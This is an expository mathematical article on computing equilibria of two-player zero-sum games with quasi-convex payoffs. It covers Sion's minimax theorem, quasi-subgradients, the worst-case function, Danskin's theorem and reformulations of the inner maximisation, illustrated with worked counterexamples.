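# Computing Nash equilibria of minimax games with quasi-convex payoffs by subgradient methods

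## The game, quasi-convexity and the existence of a saddle point

In a minimax game, one player chooses x to make a number f(x, y) small, and the other chooses y to make it large. Whatever one player loses the other gains, so game theorists also call it a two-player zero-sum game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Subgradient methods search for a good choice in many small steps, taking the direction of each step from the local slope of a function, and they work on functions with kinks as well as on smooth ones.

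In the standard case, the payoff is convex in x, meaning that every chord of its graph lies on or above the graph, and concave in y, meaning that every chord lies on or below it. Ratios, such as cost per unit of output, are usually not convex, but many are quasi-convex, a weaker property under which an equilibrium can still exist. Whether one does exist depends on a few further conditions, which are easy to get wrong.

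### Guarantees, value and saddle points

Let X and Y be the two players' strategy sets. Both are convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points. The minimiser chooses x from X, the maximiser chooses y from Y, and the minimiser pays the maximiser f(x, y). A best response to y is an x that minimises f(x, y), and a best response to x is a y that maximises it.

Suppose the minimiser has to commit first and the maximiser sees the choice. Then x costs max over y of f(x, y), and a careful minimiser can hold the cost down to min over x of max over y of f, or min-max for short. If the maximiser commits first, the most that player can be sure of is max over y of min over x of f, or max-min. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so max-min should not exceed min-max, and the proof is one line. For any x₀ in X and y₀ in Y,

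min over x of f(x, y₀) ≤ f(x₀, y₀) ≤ max over y of f(x₀, y).

The left end does not depend on x₀ and the right end does not depend on y₀. So the largest possible left end, which is max-min, is still at most the smallest possible right end, which is min-max. The argument uses nothing about the shape of f. (Where a maximum or minimum does not exist, the same line works with suprema and infima, the least upper and greatest lower bounds.)

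When the two numbers agree, their common value v is the value of the game. A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) with

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x in X and y in Y.

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot raise the payoff by deviating from y*, and the right one means that the minimiser cannot lower it by deviating from x*. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other. Bao, Mordukhovich and Nam (2024) point out in *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* that Nash's definition for two players with arbitrary payoffs reduces to this one when one player's payoff is the negative of the other's.

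If (x*, y*) is a saddle point, then max-min equals min-max, since x* keeps the payoff at or below f(x*, y*) and y* keeps it at or above that value. The converse is more useful for computation. Kindler and Trost (1989) note in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces* that if the game has a value, every pair (x̂, ŷ) in which x̂ attains min-max and ŷ attains max-min is a saddle point. One can therefore compute the two halves of an equilibrium separately.

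Many games have no saddle point. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails; one wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whoever moves first loses, so max-min is −1 and min-max is 1. The classical remedy is to allow mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the original choices (now called pure strategies), and to replace the payoff with the expected payoff. If both players toss a fair coin, the expected payoff is 0 and stays 0 if either player alone changes strategy, so the game has a value.

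For continuous payoffs on compact sets (in finite dimensions, sets that are closed and bounded), Glicksberg (1952) used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a saddle point in mixed strategies always exists. But a distribution over a continuum can be unwieldy. *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) mentions a game on the unit square, found by Blackwell and Girshick, with a continuous payoff for which each player's only optimal mixed strategy uses every point of the interval. An algorithm that moves a single point x around in X needs an equilibrium in which x is pure, and suitable conditions on the shape of f guarantee that one exists.

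### Quasi-convex functions

A function g on a convex set is quasi-convex if its sublevel sets, the sets of points where g is at most t, are convex for every number t. Equivalently, for any two points x and z and any a between 0 and 1,

g((1−a)x + az) ≤ max{g(x), g(z)}.

If the sublevel sets are convex, the inequality follows by letting t be the larger of g(x) and g(z). Both points lie in the sublevel set at t, so the segment between them does too. Conversely, if the inequality holds and x and z lie in the sublevel set at t, then g is at most t everywhere on the segment, so the set is convex. Convex functions satisfy the tighter bound (1−a)g(x) + ag(z), which is an average of g(x) and g(z) and so is at most their maximum. Every convex function is therefore quasi-convex. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex, or equivalently if its superlevel sets, where it is at least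 t, are convex.

Along any straight line through its domain, a quasi-convex function may fall and then rise, with flat stretches on the way, but once it has risen it never falls again. Every monotone function of one variable is therefore quasi-convex, including log x and x³. So is √|x|, which is concave on each side of 0 and has a sharp point there; its sublevel set at t ≥ 0 is the interval from −t² to t². Quasi-convex functions need not be continuous. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the example of the function that rounds a number up to the next integer.

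Their list also contains the ratio of two linear functions, (a·x + b)/(c·x + d), on the region where the denominator is positive. Multiplying by the denominator shows that the ratio is at most t exactly when a·x + b − t(c·x + d) ≤ 0. The solutions of this linear inequality form a half-space, as do those of the reversed inequality, so the ratio is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave. The same multiplication shows that a nonnegative convex function divided by a positive concave one is quasi-convex. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) uses this fact to prove a minimax theorem for ratios.

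Some standard tools for convex functions also work for quasi-convex ones. Applying an increasing function to g does not change its family of sublevel sets. The pointwise maximum of quasi-convex functions is quasi-convex because its sublevel sets are intersections of theirs. The reduction of the game to a single worst-case function depends on this property of the maximum.

The sum of two quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. On [−1, 1], both x³ and −x are monotone and therefore quasi-convex. The set where their sum x³ − x is at most 0 consists of the point −1 and the interval [0, 1], so it is not convex. This matters for games because an expected payoff is a weighted sum.

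The cubic also has slope 0 at x = 0, although its minimum over [−1, 1] is at −1. A zero slope guarantees a minimum for a differentiable convex function, but not for a quasi-convex one.

### Which way the payoff has to bend

Quasi-convexity in a player's own strategy guarantees a convex set of best responses only if the payoff is a cost that the player minimises. The minimiser's best responses to y are the points x where f(x, y) is at most its minimum over x. This is a sublevel set, so it is convex when f is quasi-convex in x. For the maximiser, the corresponding condition is that f is quasi-concave in y, which makes the set of best responses to x convex too.

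Game theorists in economics usually give each player a utility to be made large, and so they assume utilities that are quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Writers on optimisation usually give the players losses and assume quasi-convexity. The two assumptions agree: the minimiser's utility is −f, which is quasi-concave in x exactly when f is quasi-convex in x. Copying the word without the sign reverses the condition. (Several of the game-theoretic papers discussed here also let x maximise and y minimise; their results appear below with the letters exchanged where necessary.)

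If the maximiser's payoff is quasi-convex in y, then along any segment it is largest at one of the ends. In finite dimensions every point of a compact convex set is a weighted average of extreme points (the corners, if the set is a polygon), so a continuous quasi-convex payoff reaches its maximum at an extreme point. Two such maximising points may be far apart, with worse choices everywhere between them. As x moves, the best response can then jump from one to the other, and there may be no x at which the two players' choices are best responses to each other.

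### Sion's theorem

The general existence result is due to Maurice Sion. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that

min over x of sup over y of f(x, y) = sup over y of min over x of f(x, y)

under the following conditions:

- X is convex and compact, and Y is convex.
- For each y, f(x, y) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x.
- For each x, f(x, y) is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

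A function is lower semicontinuous if its sublevel sets are closed, and upper semicontinuous if its superlevel sets are closed. At a jump, a lower semicontinuous function of one variable takes the lower value, and an upper semicontinuous one takes the higher value. Continuous functions are both lower and upper semicontinuous.

Compactness of X is enough for the minimax equality to hold and for an optimal x to exist, but the maximiser may still lack an optimal strategy. For example, if the payoff is −1/(1 + y) for every x and every y ≥ 0, the value is 0 but no y attains it. If Y is also compact, both players have optimal strategies, as *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) notes in its statement of the theorem, and the game has a saddle point.

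Quasi-convexity seems to have been part of game theory from its first theorem, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) quotes in full the passage where von Neumann states the theorem for any continuous function with a property he labelled (K). This property requires that if the function is at least c at two strategies of the maximiser, it is at least c everywhere between them, and correspondingly for the minimiser with "at most". These conditions are quasi-concavity in the maximiser's strategy and quasi-convexity in the minimiser's. People usually describe the 1928 theorem more narrowly, as proving equality for finite games in mixed strategies, where the payoff is x·Ay for a matrix A and probability vectors x and y, and treat Sion's theorem as the nonlinear version. Sion's introduction gives this account, as does Simons's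 survey, *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, which dates the quasi-convex case to von Neumann's 1937 paper, where the payoff was a ratio of income to cost in a growing economy.

Later theorems allowed more general strategy sets and weaker continuity assumptions. Von Neumann's strategies were nonnegative vectors with sum at most 1, and his payoff was jointly continuous. Nikaido (1954), in *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, allowed compact convex sets of any dimension and a payoff continuous in each variable separately. Sion replaced continuity with semicontinuity and required only one of the sets to be compact.

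The role of each condition is clearest in a proof. *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) gives one that uses no fixed-point theorem. Let α be any number below min-max. The proof looks for a single strategy y₀ that gives a payoff above α against every x. Max-min is then also above α, and since α was arbitrary, max-min equals min-max.

Because α is below the min-max value, every x has some y with f(x, y) > α, so the sets {x : f(x, y) ≤ α}, one for each y, have no point in common. These sets are closed by lower semicontinuity and X is compact, so finitely many of them already have no point in common. The maximiser therefore has a finite list of strategies y₁, …, yₙ such that every x satisfies f(x, yᵢ) > α for some i. Induction shortens this list by one strategy at a time and reduces the proof to the case n = 2, where one strategy must replace two.

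For two strategies y₁ and y₂, suppose that no y₀ on the segment between them gives a payoff above α for every x. Then for every z on the segment, some x gives a payoff of at most α. Choose β > α close enough to α that every x still gives a payoff above β against y₁ or y₂. Let A be the set of x with payoff at most β against y₁, and let B be the corresponding set for y₂. By quasi-concavity in y, the payoff of x against z is at least the smaller of its payoffs against y₁ and y₂, so any x with payoff at most β against z lies in A or B. By quasi-convexity in x, the set of all such x is convex and therefore connected. Since A and B are disjoint and closed, this set lies entirely in one of them.

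As z moves from y₁ to y₂, the low-payoff replies lie in A at the start and in B at the end. Suppose strategies zₖ with replies in A approach a limit z. By upper semicontinuity in y, any x with payoff at most α against z has payoff less than β against some zₖ, and hence lies in A. The set of strategies with replies in A is therefore closed, and the same holds for B. These two sets would split the segment into disjoint, nonempty closed parts, which is impossible because a segment is connected. This proof by contradiction shows that the strategy y₀ exists but not how to find it.

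The convex case is easier to prove. When the payoff is continuous, convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser, ordinary calculus is enough. *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* (2025) gives a recent proof of this kind by modifying an argument by Nikaido.

The theorem can fail if just one of its topological conditions is violated at a single point, as an example by Sion shows. The minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both in [0, 1]. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y < 1/2, or if x = 1 and y ≥ 1/2, and it is 1 otherwise. For every y the minimiser can choose an x that gives 0, so max-min is 0. But for every x some y gives 1, so min-max is 1. The payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x and quasi-concave in y. Upper semicontinuity in y fails only at x = 1, y = 1/2, where the payoff is 0 even though it is 1 for all smaller y.

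Without compactness, max-min and min-max can differ even for a continuous payoff. In a classical example that Kindler and Trost repeat, each player names a natural number and the larger number wins one unit. The player who chooses second can always name a larger number, so max-min is −1 and min-max is 1. To put the game on convex sets, let x and y be any nonnegative real numbers and let the payoff be y − x, cut off at −1 and 1. This payoff is continuous and monotone in each variable, so it is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y, but the gap is still 2. If x alone is confined to [0, 10], the gap disappears, because the maximiser can play 11 and win 1 against every x.

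### A payoff that bends the wrong way for the maximiser

Let f(x, y) = (x − y)² with x and y both in [−1, 1]. The minimiser chooses x to be close to y, and the maximiser chooses y to be far from x. The payoff is continuous, both sets are compact, and f is convex in x, which is more than Sion's theorem requires. But the theorem also requires f to be quasi-concave in y, and f is convex in y without being quasi-concave, so the theorem does not apply.

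Against a known x, the maximiser chooses the endpoint farther from x and gets (1 + |x|)². The minimiser's safest choice is therefore x = 0, and the min-max value is 1. Against a known y, the minimiser chooses x = y and makes the payoff 0, so the max-min value is 0. Since the two values differ, there is no saddle point in pure strategies. If the players alternate best responses starting from x = 0, the maximiser moves to 1, the minimiser follows, the maximiser moves to −1, the minimiser follows again, and the cycle repeats.

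Let the maximiser toss a fair coin between −1 and 1. The expected cost of x is then

½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1,

which is at least 1 everywhere. The minimiser can still hold the cost to 1 by playing x = 0. So the game has the value 1, with a pure optimal strategy for the minimiser and a mixed one for the maximiser.

Bohnenblust and colleagues showed that this is typical of payoffs convex in x. If the payoff is continuous, both strategy sets are compact and X is convex with dimension n, then the minimiser has an optimal pure strategy and the maximiser has an optimal mixed strategy on at most n + 1 points. Here n is 1 and the maximiser uses two points. One of their examples covers every payoff on the unit square that is a strictly convex function of x − y with its minimum at 0. For (x − y)², the value of the game is 1/4, or 1 if both intervals are stretched to length 2.

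The same repair does not work for payoffs that are only quasi-convex in x, because mixing over y replaces f by a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. The two functions from the earlier example show this. Suppose the minimiser chooses x in [−1, 1] and the maximiser chooses between the payoffs x³ and −x. A pure x guarantees the minimiser a payoff of at most max{x³, −x}, which has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.

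Suppose the maximiser picks the cubic with probability q. The expected cost is qx³ − (1 − q)x, which equals 1 − 2q at x = −1 and 5q/8 − 1/2 at x = 1/2. The first value falls as q grows and the second rises, and both equal −1/7 at q = 4/7. So for every q the minimiser has a reply with expected cost at most −1/7. At q = 4/7 the expected cost is (4x³ − 3x)/7, which never goes below −1/7 on the interval. The best the maximiser can guarantee by mixing is therefore −1/7, while the best the minimiser can guarantee with a pure strategy is 0, so a gap of 1/7 remains.

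The gap closes only when the minimiser mixes as well, playing −1 with probability 5/21 and 1/2 with probability 16/21, for an expected cost of −1/7 against either option. An algorithm that searches for a single point x can do no better than x = 0 in this game, where the minimiser's worst-case cost is 1/7 higher than with the mixed strategy.

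## Reducing the game to the minimisation of a worst-case function

A minimiser who has to commit first can judge each x only by the highest payoff it might lead to. This is the worst-case function

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y).

The minimum of the worst-case function φ(x) = sup_{y ∈ Y} f(x, y) is the min-max value, and if the game has a saddle point, the points that minimise φ are exactly the minimiser's equilibrium strategies. Finding one is therefore a minimisation over x alone. The maximiser's side of the game becomes the subproblem of finding a best response to the current x, which exists if, for example, Y is compact and f is continuous in y. For the reduction to be useful, φ has to inherit the payoffs' quasi-convexity in x, and it must be possible to compute a direction in which to move x from a best response.

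### The shape of φ

A point x satisfies φ(x) ≤ t exactly when f(x, y) ≤ t for every y. In terms of sets,

{x : φ(x) ≤ t} = the intersection over all y of {x : f(x, y) ≤ t}.

If the payoff f(x, y) is quasi-convex in x for every fixed y, each set {x ∈ X : f(x, y) ≤ α} is convex. For each α, the set where φ(x) ≤ α is the intersection of these sets over all y, so it is also convex, and φ is therefore quasi-convex. If the sets are also closed, so is their intersection, which makes φ lower semicontinuous and ensures that it has a minimum on a compact X.

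The argument assumes nothing about how f depends on y, so the maximiser may have a finite list of options or a payoff that rises and falls many times as y varies. Letting the maximiser mix does not change φ, because an average of payoffs never exceeds the largest of them. Quasi-concavity in y matters for the existence of a saddle point. In the earlier game with payoff (x − y)², minimising φ finds the minimiser's safest choice, x = 0, but no pure y forms a saddle point with it.

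### Quasi-subgradients

For a convex function h, the usual guide to a direction is a subgradient at x, a vector g with

h(z) ≥ h(x) + g·(z − x) for every z.

The right-hand side is a linear function of z that touches the graph at x and never rises above it. A quasi-convex function may have no such vector g. For example, √|x| has value 1/2 and slope 1 at x = 1/4, so the only candidate for g is 1. But the tangent line has height 1/4 at 0, which is above the function's value of 0.

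The sublevel sets are still convex, and a normal to one of them can take the place of the subgradient. A quasi-subgradient of h at x is a vector g with

g·(z − x) ≤ 0 for every z with h(z) < h(x).

The hyperplane through x perpendicular to g has all the strictly better points on one side or on the hyperplane itself, and g points to the other side. In finite dimensions, a nonzero g of this kind always exists. The strictly better points form a convex set that does not contain x, so some hyperplane through x has the whole set on one side.

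Greenberg and Pierskalla introduced this idea in 1973, two years after *A Review of Quasi-Convex Functions* surveyed which properties of convex functions have quasi-convex analogues. Their definition requires g·(z − x) to be strictly negative at every better point z, so the zero vector qualifies only when x is a minimiser, in which case every vector qualifies. *A subgradient method for equilibrium problems involving quasiconvex bifunctions* (Yen and Muu, 2019) uses this definition for more general equilibrium problems. *Convergence Rates of Subgradient Methods for Quasi-convex Optimization Problems* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) uses the weaker inequality above, which the zero vector always satisfies, and its algorithm chooses a g of length 1. For continuous functions on the whole space, the two definitions agree on nonzero vectors. If g·(z − x) were 0 at a better point z, a small move from z along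 g would reach another better point z′ with g·(z′ − x) > 0, which violates the weaker inequality.

The comparison includes points around X as well as points in it, which matters when, for example, X is the set of probability vectors. If only points in X were compared, the vector (1, …, 1) would satisfy the weak inequality for every payoff, since its product with z − x would always be 0. A step along this vector, projected back onto X, returns to its starting point. Hu and colleagues exclude such vectors by assuming that the function is continuous and quasi-convex on the whole space.

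A quasi-subgradient gives less information than a subgradient. Any positive multiple of it is also a quasi-subgradient, so its length does not indicate how steeply the function falls. Subgradient methods that use quasi-subgradients must therefore set the length of each step another way.

### From a best response to a direction

Let y be a best response to x, and let g be a quasi-subgradient of f(·, y) at x. Then g is also a quasi-subgradient of φ at x. To prove this, take any z with φ(z) < φ(x). Then

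f(z, y) ≤ φ(z) < φ(x) = f(x, y),

so z is strictly better than x against this particular y as well, and g·(z − x) ≤ 0.

The proof does not use quasi-convexity, which is needed only to guarantee that a nonzero g exists. It also does not require the best response to be unique or to vary continuously with x. Computing a direction for φ takes one best response and one normal vector for a single payoff function.

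The normal vector is easy to find when the payoff is a ratio. Suppose f(·, y) = a/b, where a is convex, b is positive, and either b is affine (linear plus a constant) or a is nonnegative and b is concave. Let α be the value of the ratio at x. Yen and Muu give the rule that any ordinary subgradient g of the convex function a − αb at x is a quasi-subgradient of the ratio. If the ratio at z is below α, then a(z) − αb(z) is negative, while a(x) − αb(x) is 0, so g·(z − x) < 0 by the subgradient inequality. In von Neumann's ratio game, where the payoff is (x·Ry)/(x·Sy), this gives g = Ry − αSy.

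Suppose, for example, that the minimiser chooses x in [0, 1] and the maximiser chooses between the payoffs (1 + x)/(2 − x) and (2 − x)/(1 + x). The first payoff increases with x and the second decreases, so φ has its minimum where they cross, at x = 1/2, with value 1. At x = 0 the payoffs are 1/2 and 2, so the best response is the second option and α = 2. The function a − αb is then (2 − x) − 2(1 + x) = −3x, so g = −3. A step against g increases x, towards the minimum.

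A single best response need not give every quasi-subgradient of φ. For example, if the maximiser chooses between the payoffs x₁ and x₂, then φ(x) = max{x₁, x₂}. At the origin, the two best responses give the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) is also a quasi-subgradient.

Caro, Correa and Hantoute (2026), in *Normal cones to sublevel sets of convex and quasi-convex supremum functions*, study the harder problem of describing all the normals to a sublevel set of such a maximum. Their formulas for convex payoffs use approximate subgradients at the point itself, while their local formula for quasi-convex payoffs uses derivatives at nearby points, because the derivative at the point itself may not be enough. For example, every positive number is a normal at 0 to the set where x³ ≤ 0, but the derivative of x³ is 0 there and positive only at the points around it. A subgradient method needs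 only one normal, which any best response supplies.

### Approximate best responses

In practice the inner maximisation usually stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose that y satisfies f(x, y) ≥ φ(x) − ε, and let g again be a quasi-subgradient of f(·, y) at x. If φ(z) < φ(x) − ε, then

f(z, y) ≤ φ(z) < φ(x) − ε ≤ f(x, y),

and so g·(z − x) ≤ 0. The points that improve on x by more than ε are therefore all on the correct side of the hyperplane. A vector with this property is an ε-quasi-subgradient of φ, a notion that Hu and colleagues define alongside the exact one.

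The errors in g and y add. If g is only a δ-quasi-subgradient of f(·, y), the same chain of inequalities shows that g is an (ε + δ)-quasi-subgradient of φ.

The lemma gives no information once φ(x) is within ε of the minimum, because no point is then better than x by more than ε and every vector qualifies. In the example with two ratios, suppose the maximiser picks the worse option at x = 0. The payoff is 1/2 instead of 2, so ε = 3/2, and the rule for ratios gives g = 3/2, which has the wrong sign. This is consistent with the lemma because φ(0) is 2 and the minimum is 1, so no x improves on 0 by more than 3/2. How close a method can get to the minimum therefore depends on how accurately it computes the best responses.

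### Danskin's theorem and a counterexample

The corresponding result for convex payoffs is Danskin's theorem. Suppose that Y is compact, that f is continuous, and that f is convex and differentiable in x with a gradient that varies continuously with x and y. Then φ is convex, and its subgradients at x are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients of f(·, y) at x over all best responses y to x. If there is only one best response y, φ is differentiable at x and has the same gradient there as f(·, y).

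One half of the theorem has a proof nearly identical to the one above. Waugh and Bagnell (2018), in *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, give it for payoffs of the form x·Ay, which cover poker and similar games once the strategies are suitably encoded. If y is a best response to x and g is the gradient of f(·, y) at x, then

φ(z) − φ(x) ≥ f(z, y) − f(x, y) ≥ g·(z − x).

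The first inequality holds because y may not be the best response to z. The second uses convexity and fails for quasi-convex payoffs, for which g still separates x from the better points but no longer bounds how much better they can be.

*A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample that may seem to contradict the lemma on approximate responses. The minimiser chooses x in the square [−1, 1]², the maximiser chooses y in [−1, 1], and the payoff is u(y) + x·v(y). The function u equals 1 when |y| ≥ 1/2 and dips smoothly to 1 − η at y = 0, for some small η > 0. The vector v(y) is (1, 0) for y ≥ 1/2, (−1, 0) for y ≤ −1/2 and (0, 1) for |y| ≤ 1/4, and it varies linearly in between.

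At x = (0, 0), the best responses are all the y with |y| ≥ 1/2. By Danskin's theorem, the subgradients of φ there form the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The response y = 0 falls short of the maximum by only η, but its gradient is (0, 1), at distance 1 from the nearest point of the segment. Since η can be as small as one likes, accuracy in the payoff does not guarantee that the computed vector is close to a subgradient. (Liu and colleagues state this for the Clarke subdifferential, which extends subgradients to nonconvex functions and coincides with the ordinary set here because φ is convex.)

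The lemma guarantees only that the vector has every substantially better point on the correct side, not that it is close to a subgradient. In this example, the responses y = 1 and y = −1 give payoffs 1 + x₁ and 1 − x₁, so φ(x) ≥ 1 + |x₁| ≥ φ(0, 0). The origin is therefore a minimiser, and since no point is better, the vector (0, 1) is an exact quasi-subgradient. A step against it leads to a point (0, −s), where φ is still 1.

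The distinction matters to Liu and colleagues because their payoffs may be nonconvex in x. Methods for such problems usually look for a point where the subdifferential contains 0, and a wrong vector can prevent them from detecting that they have reached one. Liu and colleagues therefore average the gradients over many sampled responses, with weights that grow exponentially with the payoff. At the origin, with η = 0.01, this reduces the misleading second component from 1 to about 0.33 with mild weighting and 100 samples, and to about 0.006 with sharper weighting and 1,000 samples. For quasi-convex payoffs the aim is a low value of φ, for which an ε-quasi-subgradient is accurate enough.

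### Vanishing gradients and plateaus

If f(·, y) is differentiable and quasi-convex, its gradient is a quasi-subgradient. On the segment from x to a point with a lower payoff, the payoff never exceeds its value at x, so its slope at x in that direction cannot be positive. However, the gradient may be zero.

The derivative of x³ on [−1, 1] is zero at x = 0, although the minimum is at −1. Every positive number is a quasi-subgradient at 0, but differentiation does not find one. A gradient method that starts at x = 1 and subtracts a tenth of the derivative each time moves from x to x − 0.3x². Its steps shrink near 0, and the iterates stay positive and converge to 0 instead of −1. Dividing each gradient by its length removes this slowdown but does not help at 0 itself, where the gradient is zero.

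On a plateau, the gradient is zero throughout a neighbourhood. *Quasiconvex Functions I* (Border, 2019) gives an example that becomes −max{x, 0} when its sign is changed for minimisation. This function is flat for x ≤ 0 and falls for x > 0, so x = −1 is a local minimum but not a global one. The function min{0, x + 2} takes the same values near −1 but falls to the left of −2. At −1, the quasi-subgradients of −max{x, 0} are all g ≤ 0, while those of min{0, x + 2} are all g ≥ 0. These sets share only zero, so a calculation that uses only values near −1 cannot find a nonzero quasi-subgradient for both functions.

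Frenk, Gromicho and Zhang (2022) likewise conclude in *Quasiconvex functions* that local information seems insufficient at such a point. An algorithm can still escape if it keeps some global information. They describe a variant of the ellipsoid method that maintains a box known to contain a minimiser and searches the box when it lands on a plateau.

Border calls a quasi-convex function g explicitly quasi-convex if, whenever g(z) < g(x), every point strictly between x and z also has a value below g(x). Such a function has no plateaus above its minimum, so every local minimum is global. If all the payoffs f(·, y) have this property and best responses exist, then φ has it too. But the gradient of an explicitly quasi-convex function can still vanish at a point that is not a minimum, as the derivative of x³ does at 0.

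Pseudo-convexity rules out both problems. Mangasarian (1965), in *Pseudo-convex functions*, defines a differentiable function h to be pseudo-convex if

∇h(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0 implies h(z) ≥ h(x).

When the gradient ∇h(x) is zero, the condition on the left holds for every z, so x is a global minimum. Mangasarian's example x + x³ is pseudo-convex but not convex, and its slope, 1 + 3x², is never zero. He also remarks that pseudo-convexity does not extend simply to nondifferentiable functions, and φ is usually nondifferentiable where the best response changes.

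For the game, it is enough that each payoff f(·, y) is pseudo-convex. If y is an exact best response to x and the gradient of f(·, y) at x is zero, then x minimises f(·, y), so x and y are best responses to each other and (x, y) is a saddle point. If (x, y) is not a saddle point, the gradient is nonzero and gives a usable direction. Differentiable ratios a/b of the kinds covered by Yen and Muu's rule are pseudo-convex. To see this, let α = a(x)/b(x). The gradient of a/b at x is the gradient of a − αb at x, divided by b(x). If it is zero, x minimises the convex function a − αb, so the ratio is at least α everywhere.

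## Reformulations that make the inner maximisation easy

Every step of a subgradient method on φ needs a best response, and the lemma on approximate responses requires its payoff to be close to the global maximum over y. If the payoff has several local maxima in y, a local search may stop at a lower one, and the error ε is then the gap between that payoff and the global maximum. The usual remedy is to reformulate the game so that the maximum can be found by checking a short list or by solving a linear program or a convex problem. Each reformulation relies on some structure in f, and two of them can change the equilibrium.

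### Checking only the corners

Suppose Y is a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat faces and finitely many corners, and the payoff f is continuous and quasi-convex in y. As explained earlier, the payoff then has a maximum at a corner. Evaluating f once at each corner and taking the largest value gives φ(x), and the corner with that value is an exact best response. This takes m evaluations when Y is the set of probability vectors with m entries, but 2ᵐ when Y is the cube [−1, 1]ᵐ, which is more than 10¹⁵ for m = 50.

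Eppstein's *Quasiconvex Programming* simplifies the inner maximisation in a problem about lighting a room. The minimiser chooses the position of a lamp and the opponent chooses a point on the walls, floor or ceiling. The payoff is minus the brightness at that point, so the minimiser tries to make the darkest point as bright as possible. The light on any flat surface is weakest at a corner, so the inner maximisation only has to check one payoff for each pair of a surface and one of its corners, instead of a continuum of points.

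For some payoffs, the best corner can be found without listing them all. If the payoff is a ratio (c·y + γ)/(d·y + δ) with a positive denominator, and linear inequalities define Y, then linear programming finds the optimum, as Yen and Muu point out. Let s = 1/(d·y + δ) and z = sy. The payoff becomes c·z + γs, each inequality a·y ≤ β becomes a·z ≤ βs, and the definition of s becomes d·z + δs = 1. All of these are linear in z and s. For the cube, the linear program has about 2m constraints and avoids checking all 2ᵐ corners.

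A payoff that is quasi-convex in y usually violates Sion's condition for the maximiser, so there may be no pure saddle point, as in the game with payoff (x − y)². Ratios of linear functions avoid this problem because they are both quasi-convex and quasi-concave.

### Mixing over the maximiser's options

If the maximiser has n options y₁, …, yₙ and the payoff has no useful structure in y, the maximiser can choose probabilities q₁, …, qₙ instead. The new payoff is the average q₁f(x, y₁) + … + qₙf(x, yₙ), which is linear in q, so the inner maximisation is a linear program. Mixing does not change φ, which still takes n evaluations of f to compute, but it makes the payoff concave in the maximiser's variables, which satisfies a requirement of Sion's theorem and many algorithms.

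The price, as in the earlier game with payoffs x³ and −x, is that the payoff may no longer be quasi-convex in x. For another example, let x range over [−1, 1], and let the maximiser choose between y = 1 and y = −1, with

f(x, 1) = √(1 − x) and f(x, −1) = √(1 + x).

Both payoffs are monotone in x and therefore quasi-convex. The larger of the two is √(1 + |x|), so the minimiser's best pure strategy is x = 0, which guarantees that the payoff is at most 1.

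If the maximiser picks y by tossing a fair coin, the expected cost is ½√(1 − x) + ½√(1 + x). This is 1 at x = 0 but √2/2 ≈ 0.707 at x = −1 and x = 1, so its sublevel set at 0.8 consists of two separate intervals. If the maximiser instead plays y = 1 with probability q, the expected cost is still concave in x, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals q√2 at x = −1 and (1 − q)√2 at x = 1, and the smaller of these is at most √2/2, so the maximiser cannot guarantee more than that. The minimiser can hold the expected cost to exactly √2/2 by playing −1 and 1 with equal probability. The game therefore has value √2/2 when both players mix, compared with 1 for the best pure x.

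An algorithm that takes its direction from a mixture may move x the wrong way. At x = 1/2, the best response is y = −1 and the cost is about 1.22, so x should decrease. But against the fair coin, the expected cost has a slope of about −0.15 there, so gradient descent moves x up towards 1, where φ is √2. A mixture is safe if every option in it is a best response to the current x, because each option's gradient is then a quasi-subgradient of φ, and so is any weighted average of these gradients.

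Averages of convex payoffs are convex, so this difficulty does not arise for them. It is serious for ratios, because a weighted sum of ratios is usually not a ratio of the same kind. Pang and Peng (2025), in *Quasi-difference-convexity*, review a long literature on minimising the largest of several ratios and a separate one on minimising sums of ratios. They report technical obstacles to rigorously extending the classical single-ratio method to sums.

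### A common increasing transform

Applying an increasing function h to the payoff f preserves each player's preferences, so the best responses and pure saddle points stay the same. The worst-case function φ becomes h(φ), which has the same minimisers. If h(f(x, y)) is convex in x for every y, the stronger theory for convex functions applies, including Danskin's theorem. Applying the inverse of h to the transformed game's value then gives the original value.

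Squaring works for the square-root game, where payoffs are never negative. It turns the payoffs into 1 − x and 1 + x, and their maximum, 1 + |x|, still has its minimum at 0. For the lamp problem, let b be the brightness at one corner of one surface. Eppstein reports a computer-algebra calculation showing that 1/√b is a convex function of the lamp's position. Since 1/√b increases with the payoff −b, the problem is convex after this change of scale.

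A suitable h need not exist. Eppstein's counterexample is a function that is 0 inside a convex set and 1 outside it. Any transform that doesn't make it constant leaves it with two values, so it cannot become convex. Continuous payoffs can also fail, because a single h has to make all of them convex. In the earlier game with payoffs x³ and −x on [−1, 1], a cube root makes the first payoff linear and the second is already linear, but no h makes both convex. For h(−x) to be convex, h must be convex. Then h has finite one-sided slopes at 0, so h(x³) has slope 0 at x = 0. If h(x³) were also convex, it would have its minimum there, which is impossible because h(x³) is strictly increasing.

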